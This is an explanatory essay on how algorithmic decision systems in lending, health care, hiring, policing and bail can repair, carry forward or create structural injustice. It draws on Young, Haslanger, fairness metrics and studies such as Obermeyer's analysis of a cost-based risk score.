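# Algorithms and Structural Injustice: When They Repair It, When They Create It, and When Their Use Is Justified

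## Social structures, structural injustice and algorithms that sort people

Algorithmic systems now help banks decide who gets a loan, hospitals decide who gets extra care, employers decide whom to interview, welfare offices decide whom to pay, and police forces decide whom to watch. An algorithmic system here means a formula or trained model together with the institution that acts on its output, because a score affects people only when someone acts on it. Most of these institutions work in societies where past and present injustice already shapes people's chances. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists think a well-designed system can help undo inequalities of race, sex and class, while others expect such systems to pass those inequalities on or add new ones.

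They also disagree about the standard for judging a system. One familiar standard is whether the system treats each applicant, or each group of applicants, fairly. Structural justice is a wider standard, concerned with how an act or institution affects the lasting social conditions that leave some groups vulnerable while widening the options of others. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) popularised the idea in recent philosophy and supplied most of its vocabulary.

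### One loan application

Suppose a tenant asks a bank for $4,000 to cover the deposit on a new flat. The bank holds data on its past borrowers' income, time in the job, earlier debts and missed payments. Someone at the bank chose which data to keep. The data cover only people the bank lent to, so nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The bank wants to know whether the tenant is creditworthy, but it can't measure creditworthiness directly. Its analysts therefore choose a target, a measurable quantity for the system to estimate, and they settle on "no payment more than ninety days late within two years". They could have chosen profit per customer, which would favour people who run up late fees and keep paying them. *AI and Structural Injustice*, by Himmelreich and Lim, lists creditworthiness with "health" and "criminality" among the labels that turn a changing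 social concept into a fixed variable, as though it were already there to be measured.

The model uses the tenant's details to compute a score of 0.72, an estimated 72 per cent chance of meeting the target. Whether that is high enough depends on what the bank stands to gain or lose. Suppose it earns $400 on a loan that goes well and loses $2,000 on one that fails. If p is the chance that the loan goes well, lending pays only when 400 × p is greater than 2,000 × (1 − p). That requires p to be above about 0.83, so the tenant's score is too low. If a city guarantee halves the bank's loss to $1,000, the break-even point drops to about 0.71 and the same score is high enough. The bank must still decide whether to approve the loan, charge a higher rate, ask for a guarantor or send the file to a loan officer.

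Nobody in this sequence needed to ask about race or sex, or to wish the tenant harm. But the tenant's income, job history and missed payments were all products of labour and housing markets in which people had started from very different positions. The word "structure" is meant to describe that background.

### What a social structure is

A social structure is a lasting pattern of rules, resources, positions and habits that sets what people in each position can do. Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, includes physical things in this pattern. Planners decided long ago where highways and rail lines would go, and those routes now affect who can live within reach of which jobs. Beliefs also shape the structure. People think suburbs are safer and more comfortable than city centres, so they move there. Better schools and shops follow them, and some city districts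 lose residents and money, which makes the original belief more accurate.

The philosopher Sally Haslanger, in her chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), distinguishes positions from the people who occupy them. A parent can give permission for a school trip by signing the child's permission slip, but the child's friend cannot, because the power to give permission belongs to the position of parent. Landlord and tenant are also such positions, as are lender and applicant.

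Haslanger holds that positions arise from practices, which are learned patterns of behaviour through which people use shared meanings to coordinate around something they value or want to avoid. The meanings and the things then reinforce each other. A society that regards only some edible things as food will farm and sell those, and what is in its shops will seem to confirm its view. Credit plausibly works the same way. Lenders read a long borrowing record as a sign of reliability, people who know this open credit cards to build one, and the record then separates those who learned the practice early from those who never did.

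Haslanger gives several reasons why such arrangements last even when they treat people badly. Anyone who strays far from a practice becomes hard for others to understand. Practices also give particular people power, which they can use to keep things as they are. Material conditions can make change difficult too, as when desks bolted to the floor in rows make it hard to hold a discussion in a circle. Haslanger includes algorithms, along with vehicles, signs, and pots and pans, in the everyday equipment that supports practices. On this view, a scoring model is rather like the bolted desks, because it holds a way of doing things in place until someone redesigns it. Himmelreich and Lim are more cautious and leave open how far AI is itself part of the structure of society.

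Haslanger's *Systemic and Structural Injustice* (2023) allows that some structures are unjust in themselves, while others produce injustice only by interacting with the rest of the system. For example, a rule that rewards long residence at one address might harm tenants only in a town where landlords evict freely.

### Sandy, who did nothing wrong

Young's standard example is Sandy, a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys the run-down city building she lives in to turn it into condominiums. Sandy already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a flat nearer to work, but finds mostly family houses and a few expensive apartments. An agent goes out of his way to help her. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from her job and puts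 her savings into a down payment on a car. Then the landlord asks for three months' rent as a deposit, which is the usual policy. She no longer has the money, and she and her children face homelessness.

Everyone in the story, including Sandy, has followed the rules. Young also denies that Sandy is merely unlucky, like someone struck by lightning. A shortage of decent, cheap flats is predictable in an American city with a healthy market economy and little non-profit housing.

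*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh 2022) adopts the definition of structural injustice from Young's posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). On that definition, a condition is structurally unjust if social processes keep whole groups of people "under systematic threat of domination or deprivation" of the means to develop and use their abilities. The same processes must also enable other people to dominate or give them a wide range of opportunities. Young adds that the condition comes about as many individuals and institutions pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules and norms. Domination here means being subject to a power that can interfere in one's life without answering for it.

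Structural injustice differs from individual wrongdoing. If Sandy's old landlord had lied to get her out, he would have wronged her, and a court could deal with him, but the next tenant would face the same housing shortage. Structural injustice also differs from discrimination, which requires a decision or rule that disadvantages people because of their group, or that falls harder on one group without good reason. A letting agent who turned away single mothers would be discriminating, but the agent in Young's story tries to help Sandy, and she still ends up without a home.

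Structural injustice is harder to distinguish from mere inequality. In 2003 Young argued that Sandy's difficulties are unjust because society causes them. Jonathan Wolff, also writing in Browne and McKeown, shows that a social cause is not enough. When millions of shoppers go online, society causes many shops to lose trade, but it is doubtful that shopkeepers who still make a decent profit have suffered an injustice. Wolff therefore requires a social structure, a mechanism that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and an identifiable reason for calling the harm unjust. Young's 2011 wording partly supplies that reason, since the shopkeepers face neither domination nor the loss of the means to develop their capacities, whereas Sandy may well face both.

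Jude Browne, one of the volume's editors, proposes a stricter test, under which an injustice is structural only if nobody can trace it to particular agents at fault. This excludes discriminatory policies, although Browne thinks a case can move into or out of the category. Oddly, harm from an algorithm's badly chosen target would then stop being structural once somebody traced it to the analysts who chose the target, even if the market that made their choice so damaging had not changed. A looser definition that allows traceable contributions seems more workable here.

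### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

Maeve McKeown, Browne's co-editor, uses the looser sense and disagrees with Young about power. Young held that structures exist only in what people do. McKeown replies that the landlord's right to sell or evict, backed by the courts and police, existed before Sandy and her landlord dealt with each other. The landlord's position also gives him an interest in high rents and makes it easier for him to charge them, but does not force him to. On this account, powerful people have more room to act differently than Young's story suggests, and McKeown sorts structural injustices by how much room they have.

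A structural injustice is pure when nobody intends it, nobody could foresee it, and no agent has the capacity to remedy it. McKeown doubts that any real case meets all three conditions but suggests that climate change might, because stopping it may require everyone to build a different economic system. Climate change fits the definition badly, since people have foreseen it for decades and McKeown grants that states and companies could do far more about it.

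An injustice is avoidable when its outcomes are foreseeable and agents who could remedy it fail to do so. McKeown classes housing deprivation, and so Sandy's predicament, as avoidable. McKeown's evidence comes from the sociologist Matthew Desmond. In American housing courts, about 90 per cent of landlords have a lawyer and about 90 per cent of tenants do not. A programme that gave families legal aid in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases.

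For injustice to be deliberate, powerful agents must also keep the condition going because they profit from it. McKeown's example is sweatshop labour, which multinational clothing companies sustain by lobbying, writing their own industry standards and adopting lax codes of conduct.

The division also applies to the loan. A bank whose target shuts out tenants with irregular wages may not have known it did so. Once an audit has shown the effect and a better target is available, the injustice is avoidable, whatever anyone at the bank intended. It is harder to tell avoidable injustice from deliberate injustice, because a company can know of a harm and profit from it without aiming at it. Bufacchi (2024) presses this point in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, arguing that McKeown's account of intention needs more analysis and that it takes for granted what makes a condition an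 injustice.

### Structural injustice as a pattern of errors

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) define structural injustice quite differently in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, a paper on the fairness of decision systems. They start from a theory of distributive justice, an account of how benefits and burdens should fall among individuals. No real system achieves the ideal distribution, so some people will get less than they should. They call the result structural injustice if these departures from the ideal fall unfairly on particular groups, and they call the whole approach "approximate justice".

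Suppose every student in a class deserves a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to everyone in one small group. Grades across the whole class are still nearly equal, so they might pass a test for overall equality. Comparing the groups' average grades reveals the problem. Now suppose a bank clerk grants loans by tossing a coin. Half of the applicants who would have repaid are refused, which is a poor distribution by most standards, but with enough applicants each group does about equally well. Hertweck and colleagues find no structural injustice in the coin-toss case.

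Young would classify some of these cases differently. The biased teacher is an identifiable wrongdoer, and Young has no reason to call the injustice structural unless the marking is part of a wider process that threatens the group. The approximate-justice definition covers the teacher's case, and would also cover a small, steady gap in loan approvals well before anyone could show domination or deprivation. This makes it more practical for an auditor who has data but no theory of society.

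Hertweck and colleagues imagine a population in which only about 1 per cent of each group has enough. That society fails the ideal, but it contains no structural injustice by their definition because the failures don't differ by group. Young would ask whether the processes that keep 99 per cent short also give the remaining 1 per cent their power and opportunities. If they do, tenants or workers as a class suffer a structural injustice, even though the usual comparisons by race and sex show no difference. Sandy's case also falls outside Hertweck and colleagues' narrower definition, because her trouble builds up across a dozen separate decisions, each of which may meet its own standard.

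The two definitions of the term conflict less than they appear to. Hertweck and colleagues limit it to what a decision system's data can show, and they warn practitioners not to treat passing a statistical test as proof of justice. A problem arises if a bank passes a test based on this narrow definition and then claims to meet the wider one.

### Three measures of fairness

Computer scientists have proposed many such tests, and three come up constantly. In the formulas, A is the applicant's group, S is the score, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and D = 1 means that the bank approves.

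- Calibration requires a given score to mean the same chance of the outcome in every group, so that applicants who score 0.72 repay equally often whichever group they belong to: P(Y=1 | S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 | S=s, A=b) for every score s.
- Error-rate parity requires wrong predictions of each kind to be equally frequent in every group, so that the bank refuses the same share of good payers and approves the same share of bad ones: P(D=1 | Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 | Y=y, A=b), for y = 0 and for y = 1.
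- Equal selection rates, or statistical parity, require the bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group: P(D=1 | A=a) = P(D=1 | A=b).

When groups differ in their base rates (how often their members repay), a system can rarely satisfy all of these tests at once. Scholars also disagree about what a failed test proves. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is an important reason to suspect unfairness but is not itself the unfairness.

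### What the measures leave out

Kasirzadeh objects to the whole family of measures because nearly all of them specify how to distribute some good across groups. The good may be material, such as loans or jobs, or computational, such as accurate predictions. The measures therefore inherit a distributive view of justice. But some injustices lie in the rules and power relations that produce a distribution. Reallocating goods will not remove them, so an institution can fully satisfy its chosen measure while the injustice remains.

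Kasirzadeh illustrates this with Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has driven up the cost of housing. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans, and its in-house ethicists make the lending algorithm comply with an equal-opportunity measure. Mandy receives the maximum amount, and the company celebrates social justice in a press release. She will probably still sink into debt, because rents are as high as before.

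Part of this complaint is more about when outcomes are measured than about structure. A bank would notice Mandy's debts if it compared how borrowers from each group were faring after five years instead of counting approvals, and the approximate-justice approach does compare the consequences of decisions. But Kasirzadeh's point still stands, because if tenants in every group fare equally badly, the comparison shows no gap, and the borrowers' records contain nothing about the company's hold over the city's housing.

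It is less clear that distributive justice itself is at fault. The subject of John Rawls, the most influential modern theorist of distribution, was the "basic structure" of society, meaning its major institutions and how they divide advantages. Risse (2011), in a review of *Responsibility for Justice*, found no concern of Young's that Rawls's principles could not cover. One principle demands fair equality of opportunity, and another allows inequalities only where they benefit the worst off. Risse thinks these principles could be used to assess a city's housing, although they would not guarantee everyone a home. If he is right, the fairness measures are narrow because they apply a distributive idea only to a single decision. The research field is also broader than its formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* includes non-comparative complaints, which a person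 can make without reference to how anyone else fared, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges a few proposals about fair procedure.

Kasirzadeh concludes that one cannot tell whether a fair output has "genuine moral force" without assessing the injustices in which the whole system is involved. The paper does not define this phrase, but it can mean the strength of the reasons for or against using a system, which other reasons may outweigh. In that sense, there is some reason to give Mandy the loan, since it may keep two children housed for a few months. The likely debt counts against it, and so does the good publicity if it reduces the pressure on the company to change. Kasirzadeh sometimes goes further, calling the fairness of the loan "largely beside the point". That is too strong if moral force is understood this way. If the bank had refused Mandy because of her race, it would have wronged her, and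 the state of the housing market would not have lessened that wrong.

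## How algorithms carry existing injustice forward

A scoring model can pass on an injustice even if nobody who built or used it intended to. The remedy depends on how this happens. A hospital that chose the wrong outcome for its model to predict can choose another, but a police force that gathers its data in the same streets every week has to change where it looks. The best-documented case comes from American health care, where a model that did not use race gave Black patients the same scores as healthier White patients.

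### Predicting cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes for patients with complicated needs. Patients in these programmes get a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems use a risk score to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, commercial tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

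In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Unlike most outsiders, they had access to its inputs, its target, its scores and the later medical records of the patients it had scored. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

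The team compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores. Earlier trials and long-term studies imply that the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

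This happened because the model predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost almost the same amount, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. It also spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

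Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Even insured patients may lack transport, childcare or time off work. Distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes probably matter too, since in one trial Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Whatever the causes, a more accurate forecast of spending would have reproduced the lower spending more closely.

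The case also shows how much a fairness test depends on the outcome it uses. The tool was calibrated when the outcome was spending, but not when it was illness. A check on selection rates would have been even more misleading, because Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, yet were still under-represented relative to their need.

To measure the effect on selection, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real model is unlikely to raise the share that much, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

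A second experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients, again leaving out race, and changed only the target. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all spending in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
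| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The new model found fewer of the expensive patients but more of the sick ones, whom the programme was presumably meant to help.

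When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, its staff repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By their measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

### What happened to such tools afterwards

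According to Omar's *Unabashed Bias*, the manufacturer also defended the tool in public by stressing its accuracy for its original purpose and calling on hospitals to make sure that underserved patients got effective care. The claim of accuracy is true if that purpose was to forecast spending, but it is a weak defence of a score that hospitals used to find the patients with the greatest needs. The call to hospitals leaves them to correct an error whose size they may not know.

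Later work supports the original diagnosis. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two simple models that differed only in whether they predicted cost or the number of chronic conditions. The choice of target shifted the gap by 0.47 of a condition, in a group of patients who averaged 1.35 conditions. The researchers also searched for subgroups where errors might be concentrated. The error of the model trained to predict chronic conditions could not plausibly exceed a quarter of a condition in any subgroup they examined.

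A hospital doesn't need millions of records to look for this problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, tested a method called AEquity on the same choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. The study found that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased target.

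Algorithms are still commonly built to predict spending. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays private plans through a formula that predicts each member's spending from demographic details and diagnoses. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* warns that the historical data behind the formula can perpetuate disparities in access and spending. Predicting spending makes more sense here than in care management, because the formula is used to set payments. But if a group has received too little care in the past, the formula will base payments for its members on spending that was too low.

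American regulators have added some protections against discrimination and removed others. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that a 2024 federal rule requires health organisations to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI and other decision tools in patient care. HHS (2026), the US health department, confirmed in June that the rule's core protections remained in effect after a court ruling on its gender-identity provisions. In July, however, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which applied to practices that harm one racial group more than others, regardless of intent. It argued that the statute forbids only intentional discrimination and that the old regulations had pushed hospitals towards racial balancing.

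The department will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intent. But intent would be very hard to prove for the cost-based model, because it left race out and its designers had an ordinary commercial reason for choosing their target. It is unclear how far the 2024 duty still applies to such a tool.

### Records of earlier decisions

Changing the target helps when a better measure exists, but an employer may have only a record of its own past hiring choices.

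In 2014, Amazon built a recruitment tool that sorted job applicants by how well they suited each position. *Algorithmic Reparation*, by two sociologists and a computer scientist, retells the story from a 2018 Reuters report. The developers removed details of applicants' social identity, partly to avoid managers' biases against women. They trained the system on ten years of the company's employment data, in which men predominated. By 2015 it was clear that the tool gave higher scores to men. A degree from a women's college, membership of a women's organisation, or wording more typical of women lowered an applicant's score. *Algorithmic Reparation* adds that the developers tried to correct these effects, but the system kept using other details that stood in for sex, and Amazon eventually retired it.

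Removing the column for sex from the training data is not enough to stop a hiring model from discriminating against women. Suppose 800 men and 200 equally qualified women applied to a firm, which hired 80 of the men and 10 of the women. Forty of the women had attended women's colleges, and the firm hired two of them, or 5 per cent. It hired 88 of the other 960 applicants, or about 9 per cent. A model trained to predict whom the firm would hire will therefore give a lower score to anyone who mentions a women's college. Its prediction of the firm's decisions is correct, but using it to choose applicants would repeat the firm's discrimination.

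An employer could have the algorithm predict job performance instead, but it has performance data only for the people it hired. The data may also consist of supervisors' ratings, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that racial and gender biases affect those too.

Algorithms can carry injustice forward even when the records they use are accurate. In 2016 journalists mapped the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery and found that a Black resident's chance of living in one was less than half that of a White resident. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, suspects that segregation, income differences and shopping patterns had shaped the data behind the choice. If so, Amazon, unlike the hospital, had no mistaken stand-in to replace. It wanted areas where delivery was cheap and probably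 identified them correctly. To serve the other neighbourhoods it would have to spend more, and Narayanan doubts that any formula can settle how much of the country's past injustice a delivery company should make up for.

### Patrols that produce their own data

Police records depend partly on where officers have patrolled. If a force uses those records to decide where to send officers next, its decisions influence the data it will use later.

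Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police hold 60 past crime records from the first and 40 from the second. Every week an algorithm forecasts more crime in the district with more records, and the police send their patrol there. The officers record ten crimes in that district, and nobody records any in the other. After ten weeks the first district has 60 + (10 × 10) = 160 records and the second still has 40. The first district's share of the records has risen from 60 to 80 per cent, although both districts have had the same amount of crime all along. The forecasts would still match the police's own records every week.

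The size of the effect depends on how the force uses the records. If it divided its patrol time in proportion to them, officers would find about six crimes a week in the first district and four in the second. After ten weeks the totals would be 120 and 80, so the first district's share would stay at 60 per cent. Reports from the public also limit the distortion, but they never remove it. Suppose residents of each district report five crimes a week whether or not officers are present, and the patrol finds five more wherever it goes. If the patrol always goes to the district with more records, the totals after ten weeks are 160 and 90. The first district's share is then 64 per cent and continues to rise towards two thirds.

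In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated the process by running a published version of PredPol, a commercial program for forecasting where crimes would happen, on drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was roughly equal across racial groups, but the program would have sent officers mainly to areas with many past arrests, and Black residents would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents. When the researchers assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the program sent them, the gap between the forecasts for those places and the forecasts for other places widened.

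PredPol's makers said they left drug offences out of their forecasts. The simulation is therefore good evidence of how the method treats crimes that officers find themselves, but weaker evidence of how it treats burglary, which victims usually report.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled the general case in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two districts. The police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, and if they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, its colour gradually takes over until nearly every patrol goes there.

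Their remedy is to give less weight to a crime found where officers were more likely to be patrolling. In the version of the example where the force divides its time in proportion to the records, six crimes found with 60 per cent of the patrol time count as 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10, and four crimes found with 40 per cent count as 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10. Both districts then gain the same amount each week, and their totals move towards equality. But the correction works only if officers sometimes patrol the district with fewer records, because otherwise they find no crimes there to reweight.

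Several well-known programmes have since closed. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, an early customer, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica and shut down at the end of 2023. Since February 2025 the European Union has prohibited systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, which produce the loop in the example.

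Better statistics would in any case answer only part of the objection. Kusner and Loftus, in a 2020 essay that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, argue that a more accurate policing model would leave many ethical concerns about the criminal legal system unsolved. It could even hide structural problems, such as the fact that people from elsewhere police many neighbourhoods. (Whether a force does wrong by relying on skewed records, when cameras might give it better ones, is a further moral question.)

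### Compared with the people they replace

*Algorithmic Reparation* draws the sweeping conclusion from cases like these that algorithms tend towards existing patterns of privilege and disadvantage, because they run on data that come from people in an unequal society. These premises are hard to dispute, but they don't determine how unequal the results will be. Obermeyer's team trained three models on the same patients in the same unequal health system, and the Black share of the top group ranged from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent across the models.

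The claim that algorithms also "amplify" inequality requires comparing them with the officials who would otherwise decide. A model may reproduce an injustice and still do less harm than those officials, who learned their habits in the same society and seldom specify a target that others can inspect and change.

The care-management study offers one such comparison. Doctors reviewed the scores before enrolling patients, and 19.2 per cent of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the doctors as correcting a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9 per cent, even with the same flawed score.

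A much larger comparison comes from bail decisions, in which an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on about 750,000 New York City cases to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant. Their main analysis defined "crime" as failing to appear in court, because that was the risk New York law required judges to consider.

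The researchers faced the same difficulty as the bank that never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To get round this, they used the fact that judges received broadly similar cases but varied in strictness. They began with the defendants lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. They then used the model to select which of these defendants to jail, starting with the riskiest, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. They could then compare the results of the model's selections with the stricter judge's results.

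Narayanan reports that, in simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities. If those figures carried over to real courts, leaving bail decisions to unaided judges would keep many people in jail for no gain in safety, and a disproportionate number of them would be Black or Hispanic.

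A model that outperforms judges at deciding which defendants to jail may still be improving a practice that should mostly stop. Narayanan objects that the simulation leaves open how much risk justifies jail. Stevenson and Mayson addressed this question in 2022 by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay does grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention.

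The simulation also assumed that courts would act on the model's ranking. In Kentucky, by contrast, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score but left them free to respond as they liked. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

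White defendants gained more from the scores than Black defendants. According to the passage Narayanan quotes, the score was no more biased than the judges' own discretion. Judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within each county, Black and White defendants saw similar increases in release.

Equal treatment within every county can still produce a racial gap across the state. Suppose a rural county has 900 White and 100 Black defendants, and an urban county has 500 of each. If release rates rise by 10 percentage points for both groups in the rural county and by 2 points for both in the urban county, the overall increase is about 7.1 points for White defendants and 3.3 points for Black defendants. Auditing the score or any single judge would not reveal this gap. It is a small example of what Young had in mind, an unequal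 result that builds up from many separate decisions, none of which needs to single anyone out by race.

Telling judges to follow the score would close that gap, but it would also stop them from overriding the score for moral reasons that its designers left out. Judges often do this, as Stevenson and Doleac found in a 2024 study that Narayanan cites. A common reason is that they consider young defendants less to blame for what they do. Other overrides rest on worse judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that only 10 per cent of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because those judges used information that it lacked. A court that wants to keep the useful overrides has to find out which judges make them and why.

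In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) describe a more recent field experiment on hiring, with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. Many were randomly assigned to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more job offers than those interviewed by recruiters, and about half as many reported sex discrimination. Applicants' impressions are weaker evidence than a comparison of who got the jobs. Still, the experiment compared the AI with the recruiters it would replace, which an audit of Amazon's tool alone could not have done.

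## How algorithms create new unjust structures

The hospital's cost model went wrong because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. If spending had matched need, the same model would have done far less harm. This suggests a rough test for telling an inherited injustice from a new one. An algorithm has added a new injustice if it would still leave some group badly off in a society without the earlier injustice.

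Credit scoring can create an unjust structure by making some borrowers more likely to default. Suppose 1,000 borrowers are alike in every way, and each has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting on a loan at 8 per cent interest. A faulty score labels 500 of them risky more or less at random, and the bank charges those people 14 per cent. The higher payments raise their default rate to 15 per cent. After a year the bank has recorded 75 defaults among the people it labelled risky and 50 among the rest. A new model trained on these records will correctly predict that the first group is riskier, although the bank's higher interest rate caused the difference. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale making the same point about real scores: a lender that labels someone a risk and prices the loan accordingly makes default more likely,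 whereas an engineer who studies a bridge does not change it.

Most real cases combine new injustice with existing injustice. Algorithms seldom mislabel people at random, and they are more likely to mislabel people with little financial history, who are often already poor.

### When a system becomes part of the structure

A scoring system starts to look like a structure, rather than a source of isolated mistakes, when it lasts, when people arrange their lives around it, and when they can't escape it by going elsewhere.

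Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that AI systems in major institutions now belong to what Rawls called the basic structure, and that Rawls's principles of justice therefore apply to them. On his reading, a practice can fall under those principles because it helps maintain "background justice". Even if every bargain in a market is fair, thousands of bargains together can leave some people so poor that they must accept whatever terms the rich offer, and a just society needs institutions that prevent this. A practice can also qualify because it has a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances. Gabriel holds that the systems that help decide welfare, credit and insurance meet both conditions, since they use a person's past choices to help determine what options that person gets next.

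Gabriel argues that people of similar ability should have similar prospects whatever their race, sex or class, which requires more than treating applicants alike at the moment of decision. Where a system affects the distribution of income and social standing, it should leave the worst-off people as well off as any alternative design could. He doubts that a state can make up for a bad design by taxing and redistributing later, partly because money doesn't replace lost self-respect.

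One could object that Gabriel's argument adds little, because a welfare office owes claimants justice whatever tools it uses. Gabriel replies that algorithmic systems change how officials behave, and so change the practice itself. His argument seems most useful, though, for a system that serves many institutions at once. Ten small lenders may each have little effect on anyone's life, while the company that scores applicants for all ten has a large effect.

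Gabriel is less sure about search engines and recommendation systems, which influence people but may do little to maintain background justice. Himmelreich and Lim point out that the list of basic institutions has never been fixed. The feminist philosopher Susan Okin criticised Rawls for neglecting the family, where the unequal division of housework and care limits women's opportunities, and the list might need a similar extension to cover AI.

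Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, objects to any use of Rawls in this field. Rawls wrote his principles for constitutions and economies, and Silva calls it "too big a jump" to impose them directly on a model's outputs. Silva directs this objection at Barsotti and Koçer, and credits Gabriel with arguing for the missing step. Silva's deeper objection, which does apply to Gabriel, is that Rawls has no account of structural power, the advantage some social groups hold over others through habits and unspoken rules.

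Silva starts from a real classroom exercise in which the Iowa schoolteacher Jane Elliott, days after Martin Luther King's assassination, told her pupils that blue-eyed people were better than brown-eyed people, so that they would feel what discrimination was like. Silva then supposes that the teacher also seats the brown-eyed children in a back corner, and after some weeks no longer sees a clever brown-eyed girl raise her hand. Silva compares this with Amazon's recruitment tool. On Silva's reading, Rawls would call the classroom unjust only because it falls short of his principles, and would allow the hierarchy to stand if ending it set back progress towards them.

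Silva's criticism of Rawls is harsh. Under fair equality of opportunity, a classroom where students are heard or ignored because of their eye colour is already unjust, and any theory that takes consequences into account will sometimes permit an injustice for a while. Silva is more convincing about how to diagnose injustice. Gabriel's principles can be used to show that a hiring system gives women worse prospects, but not to explain why nobody noticed. Silva prefers Young's theory for that reason, and recommends that people who suspect a system is unjust meet and compare experiences. They may then see a pattern in several parole refusals that each looked like bad luck.

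### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and their decisions are independent. Someone who applies to all ten has a 0.5^10 chance of being rejected by all of them, or about 0.1 per cent. If all ten use the same model on the same application, the chance is 50 per cent. Each employer still rejects half of its applicants, so an audit of any one of them would find no difference between the two cases.

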